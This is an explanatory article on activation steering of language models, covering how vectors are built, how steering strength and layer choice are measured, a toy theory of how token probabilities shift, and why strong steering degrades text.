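# Activation steering: how intervention strength and intervention point affect a language model's behaviour and abilities

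## What is activation steering, and what do strength and intervention point mean?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its internal state, the numbers it computes as it runs. The user finds a direction that corresponds to a trait, topic or style, such as flattery or weddings, and adds a multiple of that direction to the internal state. The model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, don't change, so the original behaviour returns when the user stops adding the direction. Researchers use the method to control models and to test ideas about how models represent concepts. The user has to choose the strength, which is how large a multiple to add, and the intervention point, which is where in the network to add it. A poor choice of either can leave the behaviour unchanged or ruin the text.

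### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from Meta used in many steering experiments, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model used in some of the first experiments, has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers.

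Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network (usually called an "MLP", for multilayer perceptron), which works on one token at a time. Each adds its output to the vector it receives rather than replacing it, so every token has a running total, called the residual stream, that starts as the token's embedding. As McCormick's (2025) tutorial explains, the final vector is the embedding plus everything the attention blocks and MLPs have added. The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. From here on, "activation" means the vector a model holds for one token at one layer.

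Layers already communicate by adding vectors to a shared total, the residual stream, so a steering vector can be added in the same way. Before an attention block or an MLP processes the stream, a normalisation step rescales the stream's vector to a standard size. The block therefore receives the vector's direction, meaning the relative proportions of its components, but almost no information about its length. This matters for strength because the same addition can dominate the direction of a short vector but barely change that of a long one.

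### The steering step

The intervention itself fits on one line:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the activation at the chosen place, v is the steering vector, and α, the steering strength, is a number. A positive α pushes towards the target behaviour and a negative α away from it. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) uses this form, as does most of the literature, apart from differences in notation. The layers above the intervention process the altered vector as they would any other.

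The sign of α determines whether steering strengthens or weakens a behaviour. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) told Llama 2 7B that people should eat dessert at every meal and asked what it thought. With a vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and α = 2, the model called this a great idea. With α = −2, it warned about sugar, calories and fat.

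The intervention point is the combination of layer, component and tokens that the user chooses to steer. The component can be the residual stream itself or the output of an attention block or MLP before it joins the stream. The tokens whose activations receive the addition can be the first few tokens of the prompt, its last token, or every token the model generates. Because models differ in depth, it helps to give the layer as a fraction. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) numbers the layers from 0 and divides by the number of the last one, so layer 13 is at 13/31 = 0.42 in a 32-layer model and at 13/27 = 0.48 in a 28-layer model. An operating point is one fixed choice of vector, intervention point and strength.

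It isn't obvious that steering should work, because adding values at a loosely chosen spot in memory makes most computer programs produce nonsense, as Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent high-level concepts as directions, and that the direction for a given concept stays roughly the same across many different texts. Steering is some evidence for this. When Turner and colleagues gave GPT-2-XL a random vector as long as their vector for anger, its completions changed little. Raj ran a larger check on four models, at 109 operating points. Vectors built from examples of the behaviour moved the target score by 0.124 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while random vectors of equal length moved it by almost nothing. The effect therefore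 depends on the vector's direction as well as its size. Raj adds that this doesn't show the direction is the only place where the model stores the concept.

### Building the vector by difference of means

The commonest recipe for v needs two sets of examples, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not. The researcher runs both through the model, records the activations at the chosen layer, averages each set and subtracts:

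v = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the average activation with the behaviour and μ₋ the average without it. Whatever the two sets have in common cancels, and what differs between them on average remains.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that activations had only two entries, and that they averaged (5, 2) over examples with the behaviour and (3, 2) over examples without it. Subtracting the second average from the first gives v = (2, 0). The second entry, which might track the subject of the conversation, is 0 in v because its average is the same in both sets. Steering an activation of (3.5, 7) with α = 1 gives (5.5, 7). Unless v is rescaled, α = 1 shifts an activation by the difference between the two averages.

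Panickssery and colleagues made the two texts in each pair as similar as they could. They wrote out a question with two possible answers, A and B, twice, ending once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the other letter. One question for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, is whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. They recorded the residual stream at the letter, took the difference for each pair and averaged over hundreds of pairs. The vector took less than five minutes to compute on one graphics processor, since the method involves no training. One clear weakness is that the vector keeps *every* systematic difference between the two sets. If the behaviour fell on answer A more often than on B, the vector would also partly represent the letter A.

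The choice of the second set also matters. Taimeskhanov and colleagues illustrate this with a toy vocabulary of nine letters (a, b, c, their capitals and three Greek letters). To steer towards lower case, the positive examples are strings such as aab and bba. The negative examples can be upper-case strings, such as ABB and CAC, or a random assortment of strings that aren't lower case, including Greek ones. Both options use difference of means, but they give different vectors. Turner and colleagues found that a vector made from the word "Love" minus a blank prompt failed to steer a hateful sentence towards love, while "Love" minus "Hate" succeeded.

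### How the method arose

People had altered activations to control text before 2023. An early precursor, according to Turner and colleagues, was the Plug and Play Language Model of 2020, which used a separate classifier to work out how to adjust the activations. A 2022 method found steering vectors by gradient descent, the kind of stepwise search used to train networks, and needed a new search for each vector. In 2023 several groups found that methods needing much less computation often worked.

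Activation Addition, a method from Turner and colleagues, needs only one pair of prompts. For example, it runs "Love" and "Hate" through the model, subtracts the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at a chosen layer, multiplies the difference by a coefficient and adds the result to the residual stream at the start of the user's prompt. GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with this vector added it produced a declaration of love. Some vectors didn't transfer to Llama-1-13B, a larger model, where an anger vector failed, as did one meant to make the model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

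Li, Patel and colleagues independently developed a similar idea and published it slightly earlier, in *Inference-Time Intervention* (June 2023). To make a model's answers more truthful, they trained a simple classifier on each attention head (one of the small parallel units that make up an attention block) to tell true answers from false ones. They then chose the heads whose classifiers were most accurate and shifted the output of those heads along a direction associated with truthful answers at every generated token. This raised the Alpaca model's score on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

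In October 2023, Zou, Phan and colleagues described several more ways to build and apply steering vectors in *Representation Engineering*. They computed their basic "reading vector" mainly with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of activation differences varies most. A reading vector pushes the same way whatever the input, which they considered a drawback, so they also tried "contrast vectors". For these, they ran the model on the same input under two opposed prompts and used the difference between the runs as the push for that input. They found contrast vectors much stronger, but each input needed extra computation. Another variant trained small add-on weights to reproduce the effect, so it was not pure activation steering. They also described alternatives to simply adding v. One adds v when the activation already points towards it and subtracts v when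 the activation points away, which amplifies the existing tendency. Another removes the part of the activation that lies along v.

Panickssery and colleagues introduced Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) in December 2023, in a paper that later work usually cites as Rimsky and colleagues (2024). CAA subtracts activations as Activation Addition does, but it averages the differences over hundreds of pairs instead of using a single pair, which removes much of the noise. It adds the resulting vector to the residual stream of one layer at every token after the user's prompt. Panickssery and colleagues tested CAA on safety-trained chat models with seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and inventing facts. Many later studies build on CAA or compare their own methods with it. Raj's experiments leave CAA unchanged and test only how to choose its settings.

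### Why a raw α means little on its own

Published values of α range from less than 1 to 60 or more, but they are not on the same scale. In Activation Addition, α multiplies the raw difference between two prompts' activations. Li and colleagues push by α times the standard deviation of activations along the truthful direction. Panickssery and colleagues first rescale their vectors for different behaviours to a common length. Other papers scale v to length 1, so α is the length of the push.

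Even with one convention for strength, comparisons would be difficult because the activation being steered also varies in length. The length (or norm) of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured this length across the layers of several models. In GPT-2-XL, the residual stream grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or roughly fivefold in total. In most of the models, the length grew exponentially over long stretches of layers. In some models from the research group EleutherAI, it fell over part of the depth, and in GPT-2-XL the first token of a text followed a different curve from the other tokens.

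Their favoured explanation involves the normalisation step. Each layer receives only a rescaled copy of the stream, which makes it hard to compute how much to subtract to erase something an earlier layer wrote. It is easier to write new material slightly larger than the old, so that the old material becomes a smaller share of the stream. They found support for part of this explanation in GPT-2-XL, where the attention weights that write to the stream grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention output. Much of the growth therefore seems to be built into the weights. They say they have only a guess about why training would produce such weights.

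The length of the stream can also vary with model size and weight compression. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that the stream gets longer as models get bigger, which makes comparisons between small and large models unreliable. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) used a version of the model Qwen with weights compressed to four bits each. At layer 10, the stream in that version had a length of about 430, against about 50 in uncompressed models, a difference the paper attributes to the compression. The paper's α of 40 to 60 is therefore only 9% to 14% of the stream's length. In an uncompressed model of the same design, an α of about 7 would be equivalent.

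The remedy is to state the push as a share of what it pushes. In Raj's notation the relative strength is

η = |α| m / r

where m is the length of the steering vector and r is the average length of the residual stream at that layer when nobody is steering. Raj gives all the behaviour vectors at a layer the same length m, equal to the average of their original lengths, so that a given α means the same for each behaviour there. Turned around, the formula says which α to use for a desired dose: α = ηr/m. Since η has no sign, the sign of α still has to be reported alongside it.

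In a hypothetical 30-layer model, the residual stream has an average length of 20 at layer 5 and 100 at layer 25. Multiplying a steering vector of length 5 by α = 4 gives an added vector of length 20. This equals the stream's average length at layer 5 but is only a fifth of it at layer 25.

| Layer | Stream length r | Vector length m | α | Relative strength η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 4 | 1.0 |
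| 25 | 100 | 5 | 4 | 0.2 |

At layer 5 the added vector has the same length as the activation. If the two are at right angles, the activation turns by 45 degrees. At layer 25 the same α turns it by about 11 degrees. To get this smaller turn at layer 5, the user would have to lower α to 0.8.

Researchers usually compute a new vector at each layer, and vectors made from longer activations tend to be longer too, which offsets some, but not necessarily all, of the effect. Turner and colleagues found that the length of their anger vector relative to the activations fell steadily through the layers of GPT-2-XL. Panickssery and colleagues compared layers using the same multiplier, without rescaling the vectors, which they acknowledge could skew the result. A layer may perform best in such a test because it is a good place to intervene or because the strength happened to suit it better.

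Relative strength also makes it easier to compare old and new experiments. *Activation Addition* estimates that its anger vector, at α = 10, was nearly ten times as long as the residual stream it was added to, and reports with surprise that the model still wrote sensible text. The relative strength in *Rule vs. Consequence* was about seventy times lower. The two studies differ in the model, the behaviour and the tokens they steer, so this gap doesn't show how much steering a model can take in general. *Activation Addition*, for example, changes only a few tokens at the front of the prompt, and later tokens pick up the effect through attention.

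One average length, r, per layer seems adequate for ordinary text. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) compared the lengths of last-token activations across 5,918 question-and-answer pairs in eight models. From the fourth layer upwards, the standard deviation was at most 14.6% of the mean at any layer, and at most 8.5% in the four models the paper mainly studies. Because the comparison covered only last tokens, it doesn't show how much length varies between positions. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales each push by the length of the activation it changes, rather than by an average.

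Strength can also be measured against the vector's own length, and *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) gives a reason to do so. In that paper's model, the stream had an average length of about 244 to 391 at layers 22 to 24, while the difference-of-means vectors for emotions measured 33 to 59. A push of one full stream length would have been about seven times larger than any contrast in the data, and the paper argues that it would have produced garbled text. This limits which values of η are sensible (about 0.14 corresponds to the natural contrast there) but doesn't make η a worse measure.

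Equal relative strength does not guarantee an equal effect either. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) sets its strengths in proportion to the length of the residual stream vector, which in a 2-billion-parameter model was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. The range of relative strengths that worked at layer 22 made the text incoherent at layer 24. The paper attributes this to the absolute size of the push, which was 2.5 times larger at layer 24, though closeness to the output may also matter. η therefore accounts for differences in vector length between layers, but researchers still have to test each layer.

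### How researchers score a steered model

For the target behaviour, the cheapest test is a question with two answers, one of which shows the behaviour. The model need not write anything. The researcher reads off its raw scores for the two answers, z₊ and z₋, and converts them to a probability:

P = e^(z₊) / (e^(z₊) + e^(z₋))

Averaging this measure over many questions and comparing it with the value at α = 0 gives a smooth curve of preference against strength. The slope of the curve is the model's steerability for that behaviour. In Llama 2 13B Chat, for example, Panickssery and colleagues found that the average probability of the corrigible answer went from 0.57 without steering to 0.83 at α = 1 and 0.45 at α = −1, on 50 questions they had not used to build the vector. The measure detects shifts too small to change a written answer. It can overstate what a reader would notice, both because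 it is this sensitive and because it covers only a single choice, not the text the model would write afterwards.

Free-text answers have to be scored by a judge, now usually another language model with a scoring guide. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers for the presence of the behaviour on a scale they describe as 1 to 10, although some of their reported averages are zero. They checked a sample of the ratings by hand. Raj had GPT-5.6 Sol score answers from 0 to 4 without telling it which model had written each answer or whether steering was on, but did not compare its scores with human ones.

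Steering can affect two-choice scores and free-text scores differently. Raj chose vectors and strengths for hallucination, the invention of facts, by their effect on two-choice questions. In free text, the unsteered models averaged 1.86 on the judge's scale, and steering in either direction raised the score to about 2.08, even when it was meant to reduce hallucination. Sycophancy scores moved as intended, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 under negative steering and 2.77 under positive steering. Two-choice results alone can therefore show that a model's preference changed, but not whether its writing changed too.

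Measuring side effects requires tests unrelated to the target. One option is a standard benchmark such as MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Panickssery and colleagues cut each MMLU question down to two options and reported the average probability of the right one. Guessing therefore scores 0.5, so a fall of a few hundredths is bigger than it looks. Raj instead counts correct answers on MMLU and two other benchmarks.

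The other option is to measure how well the model predicts text. Cross-entropy is the average penalty for giving low probability to the token that actually comes next. Perplexity is its exponential; a perplexity of 10 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Li and colleagues tracked cross-entropy on ordinary web text, and also the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the steered model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original ones. Turner and colleagues found that their wedding vector lowered perplexity by 12.5% on sentences about weddings and barely changed it on other sentences, as it should if the vector affects only the intended topic.

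Papers use the word perplexity for two different tests, so it is worth checking which one a figure comes from. In the wedding experiment, the steered model predicts text that people wrote, and a high value means that its grasp of language has suffered. Elsewhere in the same paper, a second, unsteered model scores text that the steered model wrote, and a high value means that the text is unusual. On that test, steering away from toxic language raised perplexity from 6.3 to 6.7 for a Llama 3 model and from 8.9 to 13.8 for OPT, an older model. The second test is closer to what a reader would call fluency, but repetitive text can get a good score because it is easy to predict.

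## What happens to the target behaviour and to the text as strength increases?

As the strength of a working steering vector increases, the target behaviour usually becomes more common, slowly at first, then quickly, until it levels off. Meanwhile, the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, and at extreme strengths it gives much the same output whatever the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived these patterns mathematically for a simplified model, then looked for them in eleven real models.

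### The simplified model

The mathematics applies to a toy language whose vocabulary is split into groups of equal size, each representing a concept, such as lower-case letters. The context (the text so far) contains tokens from only one group, but the next token can come from any group. A token has a fixed probability of coming next if the context belongs to its own group, and a lower fixed probability otherwise. For example, b is equally likely after aab and cca, but less likely after ABB.

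The network is equally simple, with no attention and no stack of layers. Training gives each context its own vector h, which can take any value. Multiplying h by a matrix of weights gives a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume perfect training, so the model reproduces the probabilities in its data exactly.

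The assumption of perfect training is mild, because a trained model of this kind reached a cross-entropy of about 1.3318, when the lowest possible value was about 1.3317. The assumptions about language are much stronger, because real texts mix concepts and a trait such as sycophancy can't be reduced to a list of words. The paper acknowledges this and accepts it to isolate the effect of strength.

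Steering replaces h with h + αv, where v is a difference of means. The scores depend linearly on h, so the addition changes each token's score by α times a fixed number, M. For a given token, M is the average logarithm of its probability after the positive examples, minus the same average after the negative examples. A token with M = 3 is about 20 times (e³) as likely after the positive examples as after the negative ones, and a token with M = 0 is equally likely after both. Exponentiating the new scores gives the steered probability of a token z:

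p_α(z) = p(z) · e^(αM(z)) / D

Here p(z) is the token's probability without steering, and D is the sum of p · e^(αM) over the whole vocabulary. Dividing by D makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the toy language, every target token has a positive M, and every other token has an M of zero or less.

### A worked example

In an invented vocabulary of three tokens, A and B belong to the target concept and C does not. For some prompt, the unsteered model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70. Their values of M are 3, 2 and 0.

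At α = 1, A's weight is 0.05 × e³ = 1.00, B's is 0.25 × e² = 1.85, and C's stays at 0.70. Dividing each weight by their total, 3.55, gives probabilities of 0.28, 0.52 and 0.20. The same steps give the other rows below. The last column shows how much cross-entropy rises when the steered model predicts text that follows the original probabilities.

| α | A (M = 3) | B (M = 2) | C (M = 0) | Target total (A + B) | Rise in cross-entropy |
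|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 6.49 |

B is on target, yet its probability rises and then falls. The reason is that tokens compete for a fixed total. Differentiating the formula shows that a token's probability changes at the rate

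p_α(z) · (M(z) − M̄)

where M̄ is the average of M over the vocabulary, weighted by the current probabilities. A token gains as long as its own M is above that average. But steering keeps raising the average, since it moves probability towards tokens with higher M. In the example M̄ starts at 0.65 and reaches 2, B's own value, at α ≈ 1.11. B peaks there at 0.52 and then loses ground to A. The average never catches up with A, which has the highest M, so A rises throughout. C has the lowest and falls throughout.

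In a full vocabulary, nearly every token behaves like B, and its probability has a single peak as α varies. The average rises with α and overtakes the zero and negative values of M first, so target tokens, whose M is positive, peak later than the rest. If a token's peak lies at a negative α, positive steering only lowers its probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues infer that there is a "sweet spot", a range of strengths at which the model favours target tokens but hasn't yet put all its probability on a few of them. The example is past that range at α = 4, because the model would choose A more than nine times out of ten.

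The peaks also move with the prompt. If another prompt gave A an initial probability of 0.005 and C one of 0.745, with everything else unchanged, B would peak at α ≈ 1.90 instead of 1.11. A single α for all prompts is therefore a compromise even in this very simple setting, which is one argument for adaptive steering.

### The S-curve and the cost in cross-entropy

Although individual target tokens can fall, their total cannot. If F is the combined probability of the target tokens, then F grows at the rate

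F(1 − F) · (average M of target tokens − average M of the others)

where both averages again use the current probabilities. The factor F(1 − F) is small when F is near 0 or near 1 and largest in between, which produces an S-shaped curve. The second factor varies with α, so the curve isn't a perfect logistic one, but it is always positive, so F never turns down. In the table the total goes from 0.05 through 0.30 and 0.80 to almost 1.

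For the other concepts, the outcome depends on M. If all of a concept's tokens have lower values of M than the rest of the vocabulary, its probability falls steadily as α increases. If none of a concept's tokens has the highest or lowest value of M, its total probability tends to zero as α becomes very large, positive or negative. (In the paper's commentary, such a concept returns to its unsteered probability, but this contradicts the theorem and its proof.) In an earlier theoretical paper from 2024, Park, Choe and Veitch predicted instead that off-target concepts would keep a constant probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the earlier paper's stronger assumptions, including that concept directions are at right angles to one another. They also point out that an experiment can miss a doubling or halving of a concept's probability if its tokens are too improbable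 to appear in sampled text.

Cross-entropy gives the cost. Near α = 0, its increase is approximately

½ · Var(M) · α²

where Var(M) is the variance of M under the unsteered probabilities, averaged over contexts. There is no term in α alone because the unsteered model already predicts its data as well as possible, so a small step in either direction can only hurt. In the example the variance is 1.03 and the formula gives 0.51 at α = 1, against a true increase of 0.62. By α = 4 it is well off, at 8.22 against 6.49. The quadratic law holds only for weak steering.

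When α is small, the benefit of steering is roughly proportional to α and the harm to α², so weak steering does little harm relative to its benefit. In the example, doubling α from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly doubles the gain in the target total, from 0.048 to 0.099, but roughly quadruples the harm, from 0.005 to 0.022.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily harms overall performance. This follows from their assumptions, but it applies to average performance over all the training text, and to a model already optimal for that text. Steering can still improve performance on narrower sets of text. For example, a wedding vector helped GPT-2-XL predict sentences about weddings, and weak steering improves some benchmark scores.

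### Very strong steering in a real transformer

The simplified model lacks the normalisation step, and this matters most at high strength. In a real transformer, the steering vector stays in the residual stream up to the last layer, so the final vector is

h + αv + R(α)

where h is the activation at the steered layer and R(α) is everything the later layers add. Each later attention block and MLP receives a normalised input of limited size, so its output is limited too, and R(α) can't grow beyond a fixed bound however large α becomes. The term αv has no such bound. Once it is much longer than the other two terms combined, the final vector points almost exactly along v. The last normalisation step then removes its length, and only the direction of v is left to determine the next token.

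The prompt affects the output only through h and R(α), so its influence disappears at large |α|. The model then has one fixed set of next-token probabilities for positive α and another for negative α. This argument assumes steering at every token position. Because the probabilities stop changing, cross-entropy stops rising, whereas in the simplified model it keeps growing roughly in proportion to α. A flat stretch at the far end of a cross-entropy curve therefore means that the prompt has stopped affecting the output, not that the model tolerates strong steering.

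### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested eleven models, ranging from a one-layer transformer with 9 million parameters, which they trained themselves, to Qwen 3 8B. The others come from the GPT-2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 2 and Mistral families. The team made vectors for twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. For each concept, Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 positive examples in the voice of the concept. The negative examples were usually 500 texts that the model under test generated from an empty prompt. The team averaged the activations over the tokens of each text, took the difference between the positive and negative means, and added that difference at every position of the prompt.

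Of the eight tokens that were most probable at α = 200, an extreme strength, most rose in probability and then fell as α increased, while a few kept rising. With steering at middle or late layers, the tokens that became most probable were clearly related to the concept, such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics. The vector for lying gave a stranger mixture that included "thieves" and "truth". The pattern also appeared when steering was applied only to the last token, and with vectors made from just ten examples on each side.

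Each plot shows only eight selected tokens from a vocabulary of many thousands, so the plots illustrate the theorem more than they test it. The theory also predicts that the tokens with the highest M should become the most likely. This held when steering at the final layer but generally not at intermediate layers, where most people steer. The layers between the intervention and the output seem to change which tokens become more likely, although the rise and fall still occurs.

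The S-curve was less reliable. At each strength, the team sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts and had Gemma 3 12B judge whether the concept was present. They report a mostly S-shaped trend that was "more often true than false" across the wider set of models, concepts and layers. The curves were erratic when steering at early layers, less consistent for Llama 2 than for the other models, and messier for harder concepts such as lying than for joy.

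They traced some of the failures to ranges of strength where the most probable token was a dash or a full stop, so the model wrote degenerate text and the concept score dropped. In Gemma 3 1B, the curve for evil rose early, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly accepted as evil. When they gave the judge examples of near misses to reject, most of the false peak disappeared. So part of the misfit came from measurement error, and a user who chose the strength at the first peak would have got gloomy text instead of evil text.

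The judge also had instructions to answer yes if the text contained any word linked to the concept, even if the text as a whole made no sense, so a page of repeated words about joy would pass. The S-curve can therefore reach its top at a strength well beyond the point where the text stops being usable.

The predictions about cross-entropy held up best. On a million tokens of human-written web text, cross-entropy rose on both sides of α = 0 in all the models and levelled off at large strengths. The minimum can be elsewhere when the steered model's own writing is scored instead. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) scored this writing with an unsteered copy of the model that was instructed to show the desired trait, either honesty or compassion. For two of the three steering methods it tested, cross-entropy was lowest near the best operating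 point, well away from zero. The third method showed the same pattern for compassion, but for honesty its cross-entropy rose at higher strengths. The two results are compatible because a steered model can get worse at predicting web text while its own text comes closer to what a well-instructed model would write. The second kind of score also partly measures the target behaviour, since the scoring model was instructed to show the trait.

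### Choosing α in two steps

Taimeskhanov and colleagues use these results to derive a procedure for choosing the strength. The user first finds α⋆, the largest strength before the model clearly breaks down, and rules out higher values. The signs of breakdown are that nearly all the probability sits on a few tokens, or that the output no longer depends on the prompt. The user then picks the strength between 0 and α⋆ that produces the most of the target concept while keeping a measure of quality, such as the rise in cross-entropy, within a set limit.

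In the worked example, a limit of 0.1 on the rise in cross-entropy would allow an α of about 0.41 and lift the target total from 0.30 to 0.51. A limit of 0.62 would allow α = 1 and a total of 0.80. In the theory, both the target total and the rise in cross-entropy always increase with α, so the second step amounts to taking the largest strength within the limit. The user therefore has to decide how much damage to accept, which the theory doesn't determine. In real models the target total sometimes dips as α increases, so the user still has to measure it at several strengths. Taimeskhanov and colleagues say that the procedure narrows the search for a strength but doesn't replace it.

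### Is strength a dial for one concept?

The discussion so far assumes that α controls only the amount of one concept. This is a simplification even geometrically, because adding αv changes both the direction and the length of an activation. A LessWrong post, *a geometric account of activation steering through angle*, argues for describing steering by an angle and a length instead of one strength. Hewitt (November 2026) raised a more serious challenge in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, reporting two experiments in which changing the size of a vector, or adding two vectors, changed which behaviour appeared.

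He challenges the linear representation hypothesis, specifically two claims from a 2024 note by Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. The first is that a model combines concepts by adding their vectors, so that "feedback in an informal style" is the vector for feedback plus the vector for informality. The second is that a vector's length represents the concept's intensity, or the model's confidence that the concept is present. For example, if a text is probably but not certainly about Monday, the Monday vector should be short. Adjusting α to control how strongly a concept is expressed relies on this second claim.

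Hewitt trained his vectors by gradient descent instead of taking a difference of means. The training made the desired responses more likely, with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence to limit how far the model's predictions moved. One of his tasks was negative sentiment. When asked for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop, for example, the steered model should write something that a judge model rates as negative.

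In the first experiment he trained one direction together with four strengths. At each strength, the vector steered the model towards only one of four tasks, and the task was different each time. Increasing the strength therefore replaced one behaviour with another instead of intensifying the first. In the second experiment he trained two vectors, each of which steered well for its own task. Their sum steered for a third task unrelated to either. If adding vectors combined concepts, the sum should have produced both original behaviours.

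Hewitt attributes these results to highly non-linear processing inside the model, but simple versions of both effects can arise without it. If A and B in the worked example belonged to different tasks, the same vector would favour B's task at α = 1 and A's task at α = 2, purely because the tokens compete for probability. Adding vectors can have a similar effect. Suppose three tokens, X, Y and Z, start out equally likely, and a first vector gives them M values of 3, −3 and 2. At α = 1, X becomes the most likely, with a probability of 0.73. A second vector with values of −3, 3 and 2, used alone, makes Y the most likely. When the two vectors are added, the values for X and Y cancel to 0 and Z has 4, so Z becomes the most likely, with a probability of 0.96. Hewitt's tasks involve whole responses rather than single tokens, so this arithmetic doesn't explain his results, but it shows that selective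 behaviour at different strengths doesn't by itself prove that the underlying representation is non-linear.

Hewitt expects the objection that his vectors are unnatural. Gradient descent can search the whole space of activations, so it may find a direction with odd properties that the model never uses in ordinary text. By contrast, differences of means and sparse autoencoder features come from activations the model produces. A sparse autoencoder feature is a direction found by a network trained to reconstruct activations from a few active components. On this view, his experiments show that strange directions exist without showing that the model's own concepts behave strangely.

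He replies that he sees no reason to call those other vectors more natural, since an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is itself an odd object, and it is unclear what should count as a basic feature. He adds that trained vectors steer better than differences of means and keep text quality higher. He thinks anyone who believes naturalness matters should define it precisely and show that the definition excludes his counterexamples, though he accepts that such a definition may exist. He also accepts that linearity holds approximately in some cases, but argues that people working on safety shouldn't rely on it.

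The reply is only partly convincing. Trained vectors steer better, but that is little evidence that the model itself uses those directions. Hewitt also built his vectors to misbehave, so his results show what is possible, not how often it happens with vectors made in the usual way. A milder form may occur with ordinary vectors. In Gemma 3 1B, a difference-of-means vector for evil brought out sadness at low strength and evil only at higher strength. But in most of the curves that Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured, increasing the strength produced more of the intended concept until the text broke down.

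*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla) tested whether conventional steering vectors encode concepts, using 950 concepts, four ways of making the vectors and five layers of Gemma 2 2B. If they do, breaking a vector down into sparse autoencoder features should turn up the feature for the matching concept more often than chance. That feature appeared among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, and no combination of method and layer did significantly better than chance. The test assumes that the autoencoder found the model's real features and that their labels are right, so the result could also come from a poor autoencoder or wrong labels. Still, it weakens the inference that a vector which produces a behaviour is how the model stores the matching concept. That inference is the main reason to expect a vector to mean the same thing at every strength.

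## Why does strong steering damage the output?

Steering does some damage simply by taking probability away from the tokens that would otherwise have come next. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, this alone raises cross-entropy, at first in proportion to α². That model has no layers after the intervention point that could malfunction. Real models do seem to malfunction under strong steering. Their output becomes repetitive, or wrongly states that a number is missing from the prompt. Researchers have proposed four mechanisms: activations land outside the range that later layers can process, attention moves to the wrong tokens, the effect builds up as the text grows, and part of the vector points in directions to which the output is unusually sensitive.

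### Activations outside the usual range

Ordinary text seems to produce activations in only a small part of the available space, often pictured as a curved surface, or manifold. Training adjusted the later layers to work with activations near that surface, and they may not produce sensible output from activations far from it. Steering moves an activation along a straight line, so a small push may keep it close to the surface while a large one moves it away.

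Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turned this picture into a formula. They assume that ordinary activations lie near such a surface, and that later layers process an activation less reliably the further it is from the surface. They call this reliability validity and give it a value between 0 and 1. They also assume that average validity falls as steering gets stronger in either direction, and that this fall causes most of the loss of ability. They then choose a convenient curve for it:

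D(α) = (1 + (α − c)² / L)^(−p)

Here c is the strength at which the line of steered activations crosses the surface. L sets how much strength is needed for validity to fall, and is large when the steering vector is nearly parallel to the surface. The exponent p controls how fast validity falls at high strength. Positive and negative steering have separate values of c, L and p.

The test uses pairs of ready-made answers to the same prompt, one that shows the target behaviour and one that doesn't. "Preference" is the log-odds of the first answer against the second. "Utility" is the log-odds that the model gives either of the two answers rather than anything else. The theory predicts

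preference = (aα + b) · D(α) + d

utility = u · D(α) + w

where a, b, d, u and w are constants. Preference contains a term in α because the push raises it directly. Utility has no such term because Xu and colleagues assume that the steering vector is roughly at right angles to whatever direction tracks utility, so steering can affect utility only through validity.

With invented values (a = 1, b = d = 0, c = 0 and L = 4), the formula gives these results for two choices of p:

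| α | Validity, p = 1 | Preference, p = 1 | Validity, p = ½ | Preference, p = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 1.94 |

With p = 1, preference peaks at α = 2 and then falls. With p = ½, it levels off just below 2.

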